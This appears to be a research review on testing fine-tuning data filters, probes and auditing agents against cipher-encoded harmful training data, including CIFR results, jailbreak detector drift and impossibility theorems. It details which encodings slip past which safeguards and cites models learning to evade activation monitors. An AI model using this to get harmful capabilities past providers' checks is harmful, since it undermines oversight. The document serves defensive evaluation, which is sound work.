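| Recognise the encoding | Whole encoding families, including some that look like ordinary writing | Rare languages, program code, scientific data, and harmless text in the withheld encodings |
| Decode the text | Encodings that the decoder was not designed for | Harmless text in the same encodings |
| Read a model that has learned it | Encoding families absent from the probe's training, each with a model that has learned it | Harmless text in the same encodings, processed by the same models |

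A test of a safeguard that only recognises encodings has to measure how many honest customers the safeguard would block. A decoder should be tested together with the classifier that classifies its output, because text it can't decode may pass through unclassified, as image spam did when OCR failed. A probe can work only if the model already understood the encoding or somebody has taught it to the model.

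All three tests need harmless text in the withheld encoding, just as tests on unseen packers need harmless packed files.

### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Seven of the copies learned to answer harmful requests, each in a different encoding. Others learned harmless tasks, such as general conversation and answering questions about proteins.

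The team compared four safeguards on requests to these models:

- OpenAI's moderation service, a standard classifier for harmful text.
- A separate model, Claude, with instructions to watch for encoded content and to reject anything doubtful.
- The tuned model itself, with instructions to examine each request for harmful or encoded content.
- An activation probe, which multiplies each activation at the end of the request by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

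They trained one probe on activations from many of the tuned models, covering four of the seven encodings and four sets of harmless tasks. They withheld the other three encodings from training and used different harmful requests for training and testing. The table gives the share of encoded harmful requests that each safeguard caught. The second column applies only to the probe, because the team did not train the other three safeguards.

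| Encoding | Role in the probe's test | Moderation service | Separate model | Tuned model itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric code | In training | 0.0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, key 1 | In training | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, key 2 | In training | 0.0% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden in ordinary text, variant 1 | In training | 0.0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
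| Letter substitution, key 3 | Withheld, familiar family | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden in ordinary text, variant 2 | Withheld, familiar family | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Grid code | Withheld, "unseen" family | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The moderation service judges text without decoding it, so it could not recognise the encoded requests. The separate model did far better, rejecting every request in the five encodings that visibly scramble the text, but it missed 54% and 19% of requests in the two that hide them in ordinary writing. Its instructions included a sample of encoded text marked as unsafe, so it probably rejected many requests because they were encoded, whether or not it could read them.

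The probe scored lowest on the letter substitution with a new key, although two of the encodings it was trained on differ from that one only in the key. The paper reports one result per encoding, so the low score may be specific to a single fine-tuned model. Even so, the paper's headline claim of over 99% accuracy does not hold for every withheld encoding.

### The probe reads the tuned model

The probe scored 99.5% on the grid code by reading activations from models that had already learned the encoding through fine-tuning. A fine-tuning data filter has to judge the upload before training, when the provider may have no model that understands the encoding. To use the probe, a provider would first have to accept the data and train the model, so the probe's score doesn't measure how well a data filter would work.

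In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect dangerous biological requests from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on five encodings that the model had not learned. They then fine-tuned copies of the model to understand each encoding and applied the probes again without retraining them. These are the AUROCs of their main probe, where 0.5 is chance.

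| Encoding | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric code | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Reordered letters, scheme 1 | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Reordered letters, scheme 2 | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Grid code | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the same probe scored 0.999. Three other probe designs improved similarly, from AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned an encoding to 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards. Since the probes did not change, the improvement must come from the model's new ability to read the encoded text.

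A probe on an untuned model would therefore be a poor data filter for any encoding that the model can't read. A more capable model might understand some encodings without special training, and a probe on that model could then screen uploads before fine-tuning. He et al. did not test this.

A classifier can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate, as happened with port scans. For encoded text, He and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

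A provider could combine the two stages by training the model, then running the uploaded examples through it and probing its activations before release. CIFR suggests that a provider could use the probe's scores to reject whole datasets. But its detection rates are for single requests, and rejecting a dataset requires a separate rule for how many flagged examples are too many.

### False alarms on harmless text

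CIFR also tests whether safeguards interfere with legitimate fine-tuning. The probe was between 99.6% and 100% accurate on models tuned for harmless purposes, including three sets of tasks it wasn't trained on. The separate model was 83.0% accurate on one set of general conversations and at least 97.6% accurate on the others. The moderation service scored between 65.9% and 78.6% on six of the seven sets.

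These accuracies reflect both false alarms and misses, because CIFR gives each of these models harmless requests as well as harmful requests in plain language. An accuracy of 99.6% therefore does not imply a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The paper describes the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate".

A larger gap is that CIFR contains no harmless requests in any of the encodings. The team chose not to define harmless use of the encoding-trained models. The probe's training data had the same gap, since all the encoded examples were harmful and the harmless examples came from other models. A probe that had learned only to flag encoded text, or any text processed by a model trained on an encoding, could have produced every detection rate in the table.

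The results from He et al. are better evidence that a probe can separate harmful from harmless text within an encoding. Their description implies that they encoded both the harmless and the harmful requests. If so, a probe could not have reached an AUROC near 0.98 just by detecting the encoding.

How much the gap matters depends on the provider's policy. If the provider bans all encoded requests, a probe that detects encodings is good enough. If some customers have legitimate reasons to send encoded requests, the provider needs to know how often the probe flags harmless ones.

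### How new the withheld encodings were

The CIFR team presents the grid code as an unseen family, but the paper calls it "another simple substitution cipher". The paper also describes the numeric code and the letter substitutions, which made up three of the four training encodings, as substitution ciphers. A reader can decode all of these ciphers by looking up each symbol in a table.

If these encodings count as one family, CIFR has two families, substitutions and text hidden in ordinary writing. The probe's training set included both, so the test withheld no family. Under the paper's own grouping, the test withheld one family, but a detector that catches one withheld family could still miss up to 95% of other families, at 95% confidence.

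A researcher could run a harder test with the same seven encodings by training the probe only on substitutions and testing it on the two encodings that hide content in ordinary text, then doing the reverse. This would show whether a probe trained on visibly scrambled text can detect harmful content that looks like normal writing, which the separate model often missed.

The choice of encodings may also have made the test easier. The team originally included two encodings that were more secure and less like simple substitution than the rest, but dropped them because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in them. That is reasonable for a benchmark of working attacks, since an encoding the model can't use poses little immediate danger, but a more capable model might learn them. The team found that larger Llama models reasoned better in encoded text, and expects future models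 to learn more sophisticated encodings.

Training on more families seems to help, as it did for static malware detectors. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on withheld encodings. Adding one encoding family improved it dramatically, according to the team, and adding more brought smaller gains. But there were so few encoding families that the trend is based on only a few data points, and some of the improvement may come from having more training examples.

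The probes in He et al. did not need this extra step, which seems to conflict with the CIFR result. One possible explanation is that their training data already included attacks that disguise a model's answers. Another is that CIFR reports accuracy at a threshold, while He et al. report AUROC, which measures only ranking. A probe trained on plain text might rank encoded harmful requests above encoded harmless ones but score both below the threshold.

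Neither team tested a customer who knows about the probe and tries to evade it. Such a customer would have an unusual advantage, because the data they upload changes the model whose activations the probe reads. He et al. cite research in which language models learned to evade activation monitors that were absent from their training, and describe their own test as largely static.

The CIFR team found that signs of harm are spread widely through the activations. They trained a probe, removed the pattern it had used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. AUROC hardly fell over the first 100 rounds, and the probes stayed better than chance until about round 300. A provider could therefore use several probes that rely on different patterns. The team warns that a single probe might miss harm that appears only in patterns it does not use.

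### Testing the tuned model before release

An auditor with access to both the data and the tuned model can try to decode an unfamiliar encoding. Egler and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, with no additional training, as the auditor. The agent could inspect uploaded examples, question the original and tuned models, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

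The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. Two of the harmful models had learned encodings, one a letter substitution and the other hidden in ordinary text. In one audit, the agent worked out the substitution from three uploaded examples and used it to ask the original model and the fine-tuned one a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer, which the agent decoded.

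The following detection rates cover all eight harmful models.

| What the agent could use | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Uploaded data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Both, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
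| The same, plus the ability to write code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The paper's main result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row, but a single audit could change this figure completely. The harmless models received only 100 audits in total, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one false alarm, and one harmless audit with a high score can move the threshold a long way. That probably explains why the ability to write code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at one threshold, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at the other. The 100 audits also cover only five harmless models, a small sample of what honest customers might upload.

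The second row comes closest to a data filter, because its agent could only inspect the upload. It caught 23.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Egler and colleagues report that the encoded attacks were among the hardest to detect from the data alone. None of the rows gives a detection rate for encodings alone, since six of the eight harmful models used other methods.

The harmless models include one trained on Kashmiri, a language with little text available for training AI systems. This is a useful control because a safeguard that flags any text it can't interpret might also reject uploads in rare languages.

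A held-out family test needs adjustment for an agent like this one, because the researchers did not train it on examples of attacks and so had no family to withhold. But they knew about the encoded attacks when they chose its tools, one of which can encode test requests and decode the answers. In a fair test on unseen encodings, the researchers would finalize the agent's instructions and tools before someone else chose the encodings.

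*Introspection Adapters* (2026) attaches a small set of extra weights to a tuned model so that it describes what it has learned. The training data for these weights contained nothing encoded. The researchers tested them on nine models, each tuned on a different encoding, with five runs per model. They counted a run as successful if any of its five best guesses described the hidden behaviour. Of the 45 runs, 26 (57.8%) were successful, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

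This is a more convincing test of novelty than CIFR's because the training data did not resemble the encoded attacks at all. But allowing five guesses makes success easier, and a provider would also need to know how often the same procedure attributes such behaviour to a harmless model.

### Prompt classifiers on withheld datasets

Prompt classifiers screen the requests that people send to a language model, a task similar to screening fine-tuning data. Researchers have tested them on sources and attack types withheld from training. Most of these tests involve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, or prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as emails and web pages.

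Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, then withheld each in turn and trained a linear probe on the other 16. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from cross-validation on random splits.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Random splits | Whole dataset withheld |
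|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Four probes that scored almost perfectly on random splits lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points on withheld datasets, and results on individual datasets varied much more. When Fomin withheld the six datasets that contain only malicious prompts, the Llama probe's detection rate ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%, with an unweighted mean of 73.2%. It did best on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, but the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of those prompts.

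False alarms also increased on withheld data. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of new emails from the Enron collection when other Enron emails were in its training data, but 17.4% when the collection was withheld. The two tests used different samples of emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Fomin suspected that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using the same Llama activations. Of the 17 datasets, 11 contain only one class, so identifying the dataset is enough to know the label, much as identifying the packer was enough in the malware experiments. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points in five datasets that contain both classes. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the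 pooled AUROC barely changed. He also tried seven standard remedies, but the best raised accuracy on withheld datasets by only 0.7 points.

Withholding a dataset usually leaves similar attacks in the other datasets, so it does not reliably test a classifier on a new kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was withheld, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. A classifier can therefore miss many attacks from a new source even when they are in plain language.

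CIFR takes all its harmful test requests from AdvBench and puts them into each encoding. This isolates the effect of the encoding, but a real customer would use both a new encoding and new content. The two changes together could lower detection more than either one alone.

Training on a single dataset appears to give even worse results. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) trained probes on one dataset of prompt injections at a time and tested them across datasets. Their average AUROC was 0.58, slightly better than chance. The comparison with Fomin's results is loose because the datasets and models differ.

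### Prompt classifiers on new attacks and later prompts

When researchers withhold kinds of attack instead of datasets, the results range from nearly perfect to very poor. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) ran a leave-one-family-out test on attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The detector caught at least 99.9% of each withheld family and raised no false alarms. But the test covered only four families, all with the same aim, and four successes leave an upper bound of 53% on the share of families missed.

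*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tested detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The researchers withheld one attack family, set the threshold on the others, and then applied it to the withheld family. Average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.51 for both their own method and an older one. Predictability is also a natural way to recognise encoded text, but an encoding hidden in ordinary writing might cause the same difficulty as these attacks, which are designed to read fluently.

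In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a time-ordered test with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining prevented most of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while one retrained every week caught 99.7%. Retraining worked equally well when the detector's own predictions replaced human labels. But when the initial labelled data covered one week instead of a month, a detector retrained on its own labels did slightly worse at a false-positive rate of 1% than one that was not retrained.

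The decline was small partly because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers generated 3,000 of the 3,900 by combining 76 templates with different harmful questions, sampling each template according to its popularity at the time. Many of the later prompts therefore probably reused templates that the detector had already seen.

Piet and colleagues also tested the regularly retrained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the data, with very different results. It caught only 9% of the 1,600 prompts they created with one attack and 12% of the 1,200 they created with the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels can't help much with such attacks, because it would label most of the prompts harmless.

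A second system did better by testing a prompt's effect on the model rather than its text. When a prompt produced a harmful answer, the system replaced the harmful question with ten others and checked whether the model answered those too. It caught 40% and 59% of the new attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 1% on ordinary prompts. It caught 81.5% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset. It was less accurate there than the retrained detector, partly because it ignores attempts that fail.

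## Whether such a test can certify a filter

A held-out family test can estimate how often a filter would catch new encodings like the ones tested, but it can't show that the filter would catch every encoding a customer might use. A guarantee over a limited set of encodings is sometimes possible, but usually requires a proof as well as a test.

### Three meanings of "certify"

A provider that calls its fine-tuning data filter certified could be making any of these claims.

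| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate | "The filter misses at most 10% of encoding families like those tested." | A random sample of families from a described source, with all the rules fixed in advance |
| A guarantee over a stated set | "The filter catches every message in this collection, under every key of this encoding." | A test of every member of the set, or a proof that covers them all |
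| A universal guarantee | "The filter catches every encoding this model could learn." | A proof about what the model can learn and what the filter can recognise |

Sampling can support an estimate but not a guarantee. A guarantee over a stated set has to cover every member, as Zaro's solver did for alterations of known attack flows. Such sets can be far too large to test one member at a time. For example, an encoding that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys.

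A proof can sometimes replace all those tests. Suppose a filter uses only the pattern of repeated letters in each word, so it treats "noon" and "deed" as identical. Changing the key changes the letters but not the pattern, so a message gets the same score under every key, and one test per message is enough. The guarantee fails for any encoding that changes the pattern. A filter that can't distinguish "noon" from "deed" also classifies ordinary text poorly.

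No number of tests can establish the universal guarantee, because the next encoding could always be one that the filter misses.

### From a good score to a certificate

A provider might reason that its filter caught encodings it had never trained on, so it will catch the next one too. This conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The tested encodings represent the ones that customers will use.
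2. Customers do not choose an encoding in response to the filter.
3. Harm is visible in single training examples.
4. The model's ability to learn encodings stays the same after the test.

Even if all four were true, the result would still be an estimate with a margin of error. In practice, each premise is doubtful.

### Whether the tested encodings are representative

The probe in the CIFR benchmark, from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, caught nearly all the harmful requests in three withheld encodings. If the three were independent random draws, the probe could still miss up to 63% of encodings, at 95% confidence. But the paper counts only one of them as an unseen family, and with a single success the upper bound rises to 95%. The probe may be much better than either bound suggests, but the test is too small to show it.

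Both bounds also assume random sampling, but the encodings were not chosen at random. The team took some encodings from earlier research, added others, and dropped two that the model could not use. It acknowledges that CIFR does not cover all encoding schemes or harmful behaviours. Adding more encodings chosen in the same way would tighten the bound without making the sample more representative.

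A representative sample of encodings is hard to define. Malware researchers can sample files that criminals have released, but researchers who study encoded fine-tuning data mostly have to create their own examples. A provider's records of rejected uploads would be more realistic, though they leave out undetected attempts. A provider can at most describe the source of its sample, for example "encodings that experienced engineers wrote in one week", and limit its claim about the filter to that source.

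### A customer who responds to the filter

An attacker chooses encodings deliberately. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if an attacker is behind a share α of all uses, succeeds with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ.

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, and attackers submit one in 10,000 of them. If half of those attempts succeed, the provider can expect five harmful models a year. This holds even if the filter catches 99% of randomly chosen encodings, because the estimate uses the attackers' success rate, σ, rather than the filter's average performance. A held-out score is a good guide to σ only if attackers choose encodings without knowing what the filter misses.

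Providers can make a missed encoding harder to find by limiting how many an attacker can try. In the earlier example of 1,000 encoding families, of which the filter misses 20, an attacker who can try 35 families has a 51% chance of finding a missed one. With five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, recommend treating language-model content filtering as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. For fine-tuning, this could mean checking customers' identities and suspending accounts after a rejected upload. Honest customers would then face delays and occasional wrongful suspensions, and the limit would not stop an attacker who already knew of a missed encoding.

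### Harm that no single example shows

A filter that judges examples one at a time works only if at least some of them look harmful. None did in the harmful datasets that Egler and colleagues tested, which passed content moderation but still produced harmful models. A customer can also weaken a model's safety training with data that contains no encoding, so even a perfect score on unseen encodings would not reduce that risk.

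The provider therefore has to judge whole datasets. A filter that flags 1% of harmless examples will flag about 50 in a harmless dataset of 5,000. Rejecting any dataset with a flagged example would turn away almost every customer, but tolerating 50 flags might also let through a small number of harmful examples. The CIFR paper suggests using two thresholds, with automatic rejection above the higher one and further review for datasets between the two. A test of such a system should measure the final decision, including the review.

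### Models that learn more encodings

Newer models may be able to learn encodings that earlier ones could not. The CIFR team found that larger Llama models reason better in encoded text, and could not reproduce the encoded attacks on small ones. The team does not know whether this trend will continue with stronger models and harder tasks, and recommends checking regularly.

Testers should therefore report the model as well as the filter, because the score may not apply to a newer model. A filter that did well because one model could not read the hardest encodings may do worse with that model's successor, even if the filter is unchanged. A more capable model can also help the provider, because a probe works better on a model that can read the encoding.

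### Formal limits on perfect detection

Theorists have approached the universal guarantee from the other direction, by asking whether a perfect filter could exist at all. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every computer virus without error just by examining the code. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and his proof works by contradiction:

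1. Suppose that a detector, D, correctly identifies whether any program is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus".
3. If D's result is "virus", the program infects nothing, so the result is wrong.
4. If D's result is "not a virus", the program infects others, so the result is wrong again.

Either result contradicts the assumption, so no such detector can exist. Cohen added that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, but some virus can evade whichever detector is used. He proposed raising an alarm when a program makes requests that are rare in normal use, but warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

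The proof shows that every detector makes mistakes, but not how many. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. He also notes that the proof assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle simulate a program until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is no practical help, because a machine with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans gives 81 digits, which appears to be a slip.)

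Amer and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models. They assume that a model can produce every text of finite length. A perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, would then be an algorithm for deciding which texts are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because someone could fix a finite number of errors by listing them as exceptions.

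Whether a suitable algorithm exists depends on the rule. A program can check text against a list of banned phrases without error, but no program can do the same for a rule against computer code that would perform a harmful action when run, or against messages that would lead an idealised reader to do harm. This reader follows any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and the researchers stress that this is not a theorem about real people.

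These results do not strictly apply to fine-tuning data, because every upload has a limited size. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, so a list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. But if the rule is undecidable when text length is unlimited, no general method can produce the correct filter for every length limit. Amer and colleagues also show that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. For any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of the permitted outputs, but their proof gives no general way to build it.

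### Limits that apply to short texts

Glukhov and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion for texts of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text stays forbidden when it is rewritten in a way the recipient can reverse. Any text could be a rewriting of some forbidden text, so a filter that has no information about which rewritings the recipient can reverse must either block everything or let everything through.

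The argument assumes that the model can apply any rewriting the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues admit that language models may fail at this, though tools for running code could help. More seriously, the argument also counts rewritings in which the key holds all the information. If two people agree that "good morning" stands for a particular forbidden manual, the greeting is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the manual.

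Fine-tuning is a more restricted case. The recipient is the model, which has to learn the decoding method from the uploaded data unless it can already decode it. The provider has both the data and the model, so it has information about the recipient that a filter may otherwise lack. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent worked out one encoding from three uploaded examples, but this doesn't show whether a provider could do the same for every learnable encoding at a reasonable cost.

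*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

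The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also concerns specially constructed models, whose behavior Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They point out that attackers have exploited seemingly artificial weaknesses before, including one in 2016 that let them steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that any current model behaves like the constructed ones.

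Ball and colleagues also prove limits for filters with much more computing time. These proofs assume that the attacker and the model share a secret, or that the attacker uses a public key whose private key only the model has. Such an arrangement is easier to imagine with fine-tuning, because the customer helps to train the model. But the provider also has anything the model learns from the upload, so it is unclear whether such a secret could stay hidden from a provider that inspects both the data and the trained model.

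Together, these theorems are a strong reason not to promise perfect detection from a filter that classifies text by meaning without access to the model. They do not give an error rate for any real filter. They also do not show that a probe must fail if it reads the activations of a model that has learned the encoding, because the main theorem of Ball and colleagues assumes the filter has no such access.

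### Accepting only stated formats

A provider could check an input's form instead of its meaning by publishing a list of accepted formats and rejecting everything else. A program can enforce many such rules exactly, and the provider doesn't need to predict which encodings customers will invent.

The rule has to be very strict to work. Requiring ordinary English would stop visibly scrambled text, but two of the seven encodings in CIFR hide their content in ordinary writing. Glukhov and colleagues make the general point that a text can satisfy every rule about its form and still be a rewriting of something forbidden. They conclude that only very restrictive rules would help, such as a fixed set of approved inputs and outputs, and that these would make the model less useful.

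Some customers could accept such limits. A company that wants a model to sort customer reviews into five categories needs only five possible answers. Each answer can carry at most 2.3 bits, far too little for harmful instructions, though a long series of answers could carry more. The provider would also have to enforce the limit when the customer uses the model, because restricting only the training data does not stop the model from writing longer answers later.

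Other customers would lose the service entirely. The harmless datasets in CIFR include questions about proteins, and protein sequences look like random letters to anyone unfamiliar with the notation. A strict format rule might also reject program code, chemical formulas or languages that the filter handles badly. Amer and colleagues warn that excessive blocking can make people less safe, because the blocked material may include warnings about a danger or ways to remedy it. A rule that kept out medical researchers would do this kind of harm, and a detection rate would not measure it.

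### Limiting the claim to one model

A provider could instead claim only that its filter catches encodings that a particular model can learn. This narrower claim is easier to test, because the provider can train copies of the model and see which encodings they learn.

A failed attempt to teach a model an encoding does not prove that the model cannot learn it. The CIFR team found Llama 3.1 8B too weak for its encoded attacks, yet He and colleagues later trained the same model to understand five encodings. The two results are compatible, because recognising what an encoded request means is easier than reasoning and answering in the encoding. But they show that whether a model can learn an encoding depends on the task and the training method. As CIFR describes the problem, the customer also controls training settings such as the learning rate. A provider that wants to rely on the claim that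 a model cannot learn an encoding should fix those settings, which makes the service less flexible for everyone else.

The tests also take a lot of computation. The CIFR team used four high-end processors to fine-tune its models, and a study of 60 encoding families would need at least 60 tuned copies, and more to check that the results are stable. The provider would have to repeat the work for each new model.

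### Testing the tuned model

Another option is to test the model's behaviour after fine-tuning and before release. This can reveal harm that no single training example shows. But it is hard to know what to ask, because a model may answer harmful requests only in the encoding.

Egler and colleagues found that their auditing agent detected 19.4% of harmful models at a false-positive rate of 1% when it could use only a standard set of harmful requests, and 47.7% when it could also read the data, question both models and adapt the requests. Adapting the requests accounts for only part of the difference. An agent that had the data and both models but used the standard requests detected 35.6% at the same false-positive rate, and at a rate of 5% it did slightly better than the agent that adapted them. The researchers' own checks of the models are clearer evidence that adaptation matters, because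 some harmful models looked fairly safe until the researchers put their requests in the right form.

Honest customers' models would sometimes fail this kind of test, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to real weaknesses in the harmless models. A provider may reasonably refuse to release such a model, but it then needs to explain the problem to a customer who did nothing wrong, and it will already have paid for the training.

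### Adding independent layers

A provider can combine a data filter with tests of the tuned model and monitoring during use. If each of these three layers missed 10% of attacks and their misses were independent, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If all three missed the same attacks, 10% would get past.

The results from CIFR suggest that different models tend to miss the same encodings. When judging requests, both the separate model and the tuned model did worst on the two encodings hidden in ordinary writing. An attacker needs only one encoding that every layer misses, so layers help most when they rely on different evidence. Cohen similarly recommended a variety of defences against viruses, so that no single virus could defeat them all.

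False alarms add up as well. Three layers that each reject 1% of harmless jobs would together reject almost 3% if their errors were independent.

Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can stop every action on a fixed list, such as deleting a file, if it observes all of a program's actions and can block each one in time. The encoding of the user's request doesn't matter, because the monitor responds to the action. Evans likewise sees no theoretical barrier to perfect detection by behaviour, but notes how hard it is to define harmful behaviour without also blocking useful programs. Such monitoring is valuable for AI agents that operate other software, but it does not help when the harmful result is the text of an answer.

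### A stronger test

The filter itself still needs a better test, whichever of these options is used. The following design would address most of the weaknesses described above.

1. Freeze the filter, the model, the training settings and the rule for rejecting a dataset. Record the date.
2. Ask several outside teams to write new encodings without access to the filter's training data. Keep the encodings confidential.
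3. Have someone outside the filter's development team group the encodings by decoding method before any results are known. Each group counts as one family.
4. Train a copy of the model on each encoding to check that the model can use it. Report how many encodings fail this check, and keep them for tests of later models.
5. Prepare harmful and harmless datasets in every encoding. Add harmless data that merely looks encoded, such as program code, protein sequences and text in rare languages.
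6. Set the threshold on separate harmless datasets so that the filter rejects 1% of them. Do not adjust it afterwards.
7. Decide what counts as catching a family, for example rejecting at least 90% of its harmful datasets.
8. Run the test once. Publish the detection rate for every family and for the worst encoding, with a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless data.
9. Give other teams a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of attempts to find an encoding that the filter misses. Report how many teams succeed.
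10. Set an expiry date, and end the claim earlier if the provider changes the model, the filter or the training settings.

Step 8 follows Zaro's practice of reporting each family at a fixed false-positive rate. The result for the worst encoding needs enough datasets to be reliable. Suppose there are 30 families, the filter's true detection rate on each is 95%, and the test uses ten datasets per family. By chance alone, the filter would catch eight or fewer of the ten datasets in two or three families and appear to fail on them. With 100 datasets per family, such apparent failures would be much rarer. If the team repeats the test on the worst encoding with new datasets, it should publish both results.

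Measuring the false-positive rate also takes a large sample. The study by Egler and colleagues had five harmless models. If a filter rejected none of five harmless datasets, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a provider would need 299 harmless datasets with no rejections. A data filter can judge these without further training of the model, so this part of the test takes fairly little compute. Harmless datasets in the new encodings need separate treatment, because rejecting them follows policy if the provider bans all encoded text but counts as a false positive otherwise.

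If the filter caught all 30 families, the upper bound on the share of families missed would be 9.5%. If it missed two, the bound would be about 20%. Either bound applies only to families that similar teams would write under similar conditions. The searches in step 9 give a separate estimate for opponents who respond to the filter, and the provider should not combine the two estimates into one score.

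The expiry date is a matter of judgement. Piet and colleagues tested a jailbreak detector that was left unchanged, and it became clearly worse within nine months, even though the attacks changed slowly. A period of several months therefore seems easier to defend than one of several years. Designers can study the test encodings to improve the filter, but the next test will then need new ones.

The provider could then publish a claim in the form Amer and colleagues recommend, stating the tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of adversary it covers. They also say the policy should name who reviews the filter's mistakes. For a fine-tuning service, that means someone with the authority to restore a wrongly rejected job and to withdraw the claim when an encoding gets through.
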